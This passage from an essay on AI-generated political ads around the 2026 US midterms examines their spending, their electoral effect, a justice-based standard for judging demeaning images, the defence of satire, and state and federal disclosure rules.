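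For the same reason, the table exaggerates how quickly things changed. In May the researchers had only just begun coding ads for AI themselves, so some of the later increase must come from looking harder. That may also explain part of the fall in disclaimers, since coders can find AI ads that neither the sponsor nor the press identified. But the increase is too big for the method alone to explain. Twenty of the 33 ads in the first count had appeared since the beginning of April, and the same group had used AdImpact's data to look for AI ads two years earlier.

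The $137 million spending figure measures what campaigns paid to show the ads, and AI doesn't make airtime cheaper. The figure counts an ad with one synthetic handshake the same as one with a synthetic candidate, so it doesn't measure how much of each ad AI made. Total spending on political ads had passed $10 billion by late October, according to Dale Leal, so the $137 million was about 1.4 per cent of the total.

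Ridout thinks Republicans used AI more because their voters were more likely to accept it, at least while Trump was praising the industry. Democrats tried to benefit from refusing to use it. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that they presented the ads as typical of a party that doesn't care about the truth. Paxton's video attacked Talarico's dignity, but it also gave him a chance to claim more integrity than Paxton. Talarico replied that he had tried to ban deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) and that "they are lying about a candidate in this race".

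### Whether the ads worked

Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Republicans lost heavily overall, and their strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, in The New York Times, reports that three Republican-endorsed men also lost a school board election near Columbus, Ohio, after publishing AI clips of their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things.

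The Republican losses in November do not show whether the ads worked. An ad that cut a candidate's losing margin from five points to four would have worked, even though he lost. Since Republicans sponsored about four-fifths of the ads, almost anything that hurt Republicans in 2026 would make AI ads look ineffective. Campaigns may also have used their most provocative material in races they were already worried about. Paxton's win over Cornyn after the dancing video does not show that the video worked either, because he could have won the Republican primary for many other reasons.

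Earlier research gives some reason to expect small effects on votes. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite work suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about a candidate, although one candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat. On the question of trust, Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he worries more about politicians dismissing real recordings as fakes than about fakes duping people. If that happens, the notorious councillor might gain from AI both by mocking a rival with a false video and by denying a true one.

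An ad can also fail with voters and still benefit the candidate. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that the cartoonish AI videos for Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026, were really aimed at sympathetic influencers elsewhere, who could bring him donations, followers and a national profile. People outside the city could not vote for him, but a politician who wants attention may reasonably prefer a video that two million strangers enjoy to a leaflet that wins him 500 votes.

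A better test would show randomly chosen groups of voters different versions of the same attack: an AI video of Talarico at his desk, a video of an actor playing him, or his actual words in plain text. Sarah Kreps, who also ran the experiment with AI letters to legislators, suspects that the plain quotations would have served Paxton better, because many voters on both sides distrust AI. Researchers should ask about more than votes, such as how much participants respect Talarico, how much they think other people respect him, whether they think less of Paxton, and whether they would share the ad. Comparing the groups' answers would show whether AI adds anything to an insult that campaigns could already make by filming an actor.

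### Judging a picture by whether it is just

The usual complaint about these videos, that they are inaccurate, works well against a realistic clip of a candidate confessing to a crime but not against an insult that nobody believes. In September 2025 Trump posted an AI video in which Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, wears a sombrero and a curled moustache while mariachi music plays. Few viewers can have thought that he had really dressed up. Jeffries called the video racist, an objection that a fact-checker can't settle.

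In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) offer a different standard. They write about how AI systems depict social groups, not about campaign ads, but much of their argument applies to both. AI researchers often ask whether such depictions are accurate and try to fix those that aren't. Engelmann and Susser think the more basic test is whether a depiction is just, which they judge by Fraser's standard of equal participation.

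They find several problems with relying on accuracy. An accurate picture can help keep a group down. When Safiya Noble examined image searches, "doctors" brought up mostly men and "nurses" mostly women, which roughly matched the American workforce but also reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-ranking job. Aiming for accuracy also raises Fraser's worry about treating identities as fixed, because a group may have no settled identity to compare the picture with.

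They also think a picture can be inaccurate without being unjust. The inaccuracy matters morally if it helps lower people's standing so that they can't participate as equals. Prabowo's cartoon is wildly inaccurate, but it doesn't lower anyone's standing. One might object that it distracts voters from his past, but that is a complaint about honesty. Cornyn had been a senator for more than twenty years when the dancing video appeared, and the video didn't stop him from campaigning, speaking or being heard. His dignity may have suffered, but not every injury to a powerful man's pride counts as misrecognition in Fraser's theory.

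The sombrero video is worse by this standard, because its joke depends on the audience finding Mexican dress ridiculous or contemptible. The insult to Jeffries therefore also demeans Mexican Americans, who had no part in the quarrel. The fighter-jet video is also hard to defend, because its targets were citizens using their right to protest and it was their president who showed them covered in sludge. If the Ohio clips mocked the women's policies, they were rough campaigning, but if the joke was that women who speak in public are hysterical, they would give other women a reason not to run.

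Flattering pictures can also fail the test, because Engelmann and Susser count leaving a group out as a way of demeaning it. Suppose a council candidate publishes an AI picture called "The city we love", with hundreds of happy residents and no sign of the religious minority. The picture doesn't insult the minority, but if every campaign produced such pictures, its members could reasonably conclude that their neighbours didn't think of them as part of the city.

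Fraser's theory is mainly about institutions and lasting patterns of value, so it is hard to apply to a single thirty-second ad. One video almost never prevents anyone from participating as an equal. The argument is therefore strongest when the same kind of insult recurs or comes from someone who holds public power. A president's post is closer to an institutional act than a supporter's meme is, even if the pictures are identical.

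Justice also shouldn't replace accuracy altogether as a standard. People with very different politics can often agree on whether Talarico said something, but they are much less likely to agree on whether a joke about him is unjust. Each party will consider its own jokes just.

### The defence of satire

Caricature has always been inaccurate and often cruel. A cartoonist who draws a minister as a pig doesn't want anyone to think he is one, and she may be making a fair point about his greed. Satire is also one of the few ways people with no power can lower the status of people who have a lot. If AI lets a resident who can't draw make a good cartoon of the council leader, that looks like a gain for equality. A rule against demeaning images would most help politicians who have earned ridicule.

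Two Indian videos from May 2024 show how this can go wrong. One showed the prime minister, Narendra Modi, dancing on a stage. He shared it himself and said he had enjoyed it. The other gave similar treatment to Mamata Banerjee, an opponent of Modi who then governed the state of West Bengal, and police there investigated. The jokes were nearly the same, but Modi gained by laughing, while the police response made an ordinary joke look like a crime. (Banerjee's defenders might say that ridicule costs a woman in politics more than it costs a man, which could be true and still wouldn't justify sending the police.)

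Politicians also use satire as an excuse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, defended the fighter-jet video by saying Trump was using satire to make a point. That may be accurate, but the traditional case for satire is much weaker when the most powerful person in a country aims it at private citizens. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over an AI ad that allegedly lacked the required label, according to Axios. The Republican said it was satire. Any exemption for satire will attract this defence, because an ad that amuses people who know the facts can still deceive those who don't.

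Engelmann and Susser's argument doesn't support giving officials power over such images. They accept that no formula can show whether people can participate as equals, and conclude that the public has to debate the question. A ruling by an election official who owes his post to a party is a poor substitute for that debate. Their standard is therefore better as a basis for criticism than for law. Voters, journalists and a candidate's own colleagues can call the sombrero video demeaning without asking anyone to ban it.

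The case for regulating deception is stronger, but such laws must also leave room for parody. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content, finding that it probably violated free speech. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris had sued to challenge the law.

### Disclosure rules

Most American states that regulate AI ads require a label instead of banning them. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than 30 states had some law on the subject, but there was no federal rule. Gueorguieva and colleagues find that the state laws mostly cover "materially deceptive" content and that most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. No court has yet settled which uses of AI the laws cover.

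A label can correct a false belief if viewers notice it in time. The label in Paxton's ad about Talarico appeared only 20 seconds in. Scott Brennen, a researcher who studies political ads, told Jackson (2026) that viewers typically don't notice disclaimers. The label's wording also matters. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates research shows* (2024) describes an experiment that compared the labels used in Michigan and Florida. People who saw the Michigan label, which includes the word "manipulated", generally guessed that ordinary video editing was responsible, much like people who saw no label.

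The same research found that a label can hurt the candidate who runs the ad. That is good if it discourages deception, but it also gives campaigns an incentive to omit the label and hope nobody checks. A Florida-style rule that covers every use of AI strengthens that incentive, because a candidate who used AI for a harmless street scene risks the same suspicion as one who fabricated a speech. If every use of AI carries the label, viewers may also stop treating it as a warning.

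There is little sign that the laws have changed what campaigns do. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that candidates in states with AI laws didn't produce measurably less AI content overall, though they did produce modestly less in federal races. This is a weak test because the study counted all detectable AI content, including uses the laws allow, such as an AI-written biography or a picture of a sunset. A law could stop every deceptive video in a state and hardly affect the total. The study also found that campaigns often don't disclose AI use, but this is weak evidence about the laws' effect too, because in many cases no law required disclosure.

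Brennen thinks lawmakers should regulate deception whether a campaign uses AI, Photoshop or an actor. This seems right in principle. If Paxton had hired lookalikes to play Cornyn and Crockett, viewers would have seen much the same insult, but an AI labeling rule wouldn't have applied. The argument for a special rule is that AI makes convincing fakes cheap enough for a school board candidate to produce, and small races have few journalists to expose them.

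Congress has several proposals before it. U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026), a Senate bill from July, would clarify that an existing ban on fraudulently claiming to act for a campaign also covers AI content. The bill would help against a fake message in which Talarico asks for donations, but it probably wouldn't affect a mocking ad that openly came from Paxton. In October, Congresswoman Shontel Brown proposed that altered or simulated video and audio of candidates carry a written notice or an "AI" symbol similar to the copyright sign.

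Gueorguieva and colleagues also want platforms to help identify AI content and campaigns to report what they spend on AI, duties that don't depend on the viewer. Spending reports would make counts like Wesleyan's more complete, but they would miss anything made with free tools, which most small campaigns could rely on.

Public disapproval may restrain campaigns more than any of this. In a poll by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, reported by Greenwood, 95 per cent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he had never said. But people don't always punish what they tell pollsters they dislike, especially when their own side does it. The question was also about invented speech, and the ward councillor doesn't speak in the drain video. If the notorious councillor put an "AI" symbol in the corner, he also met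 the disclosure rules.
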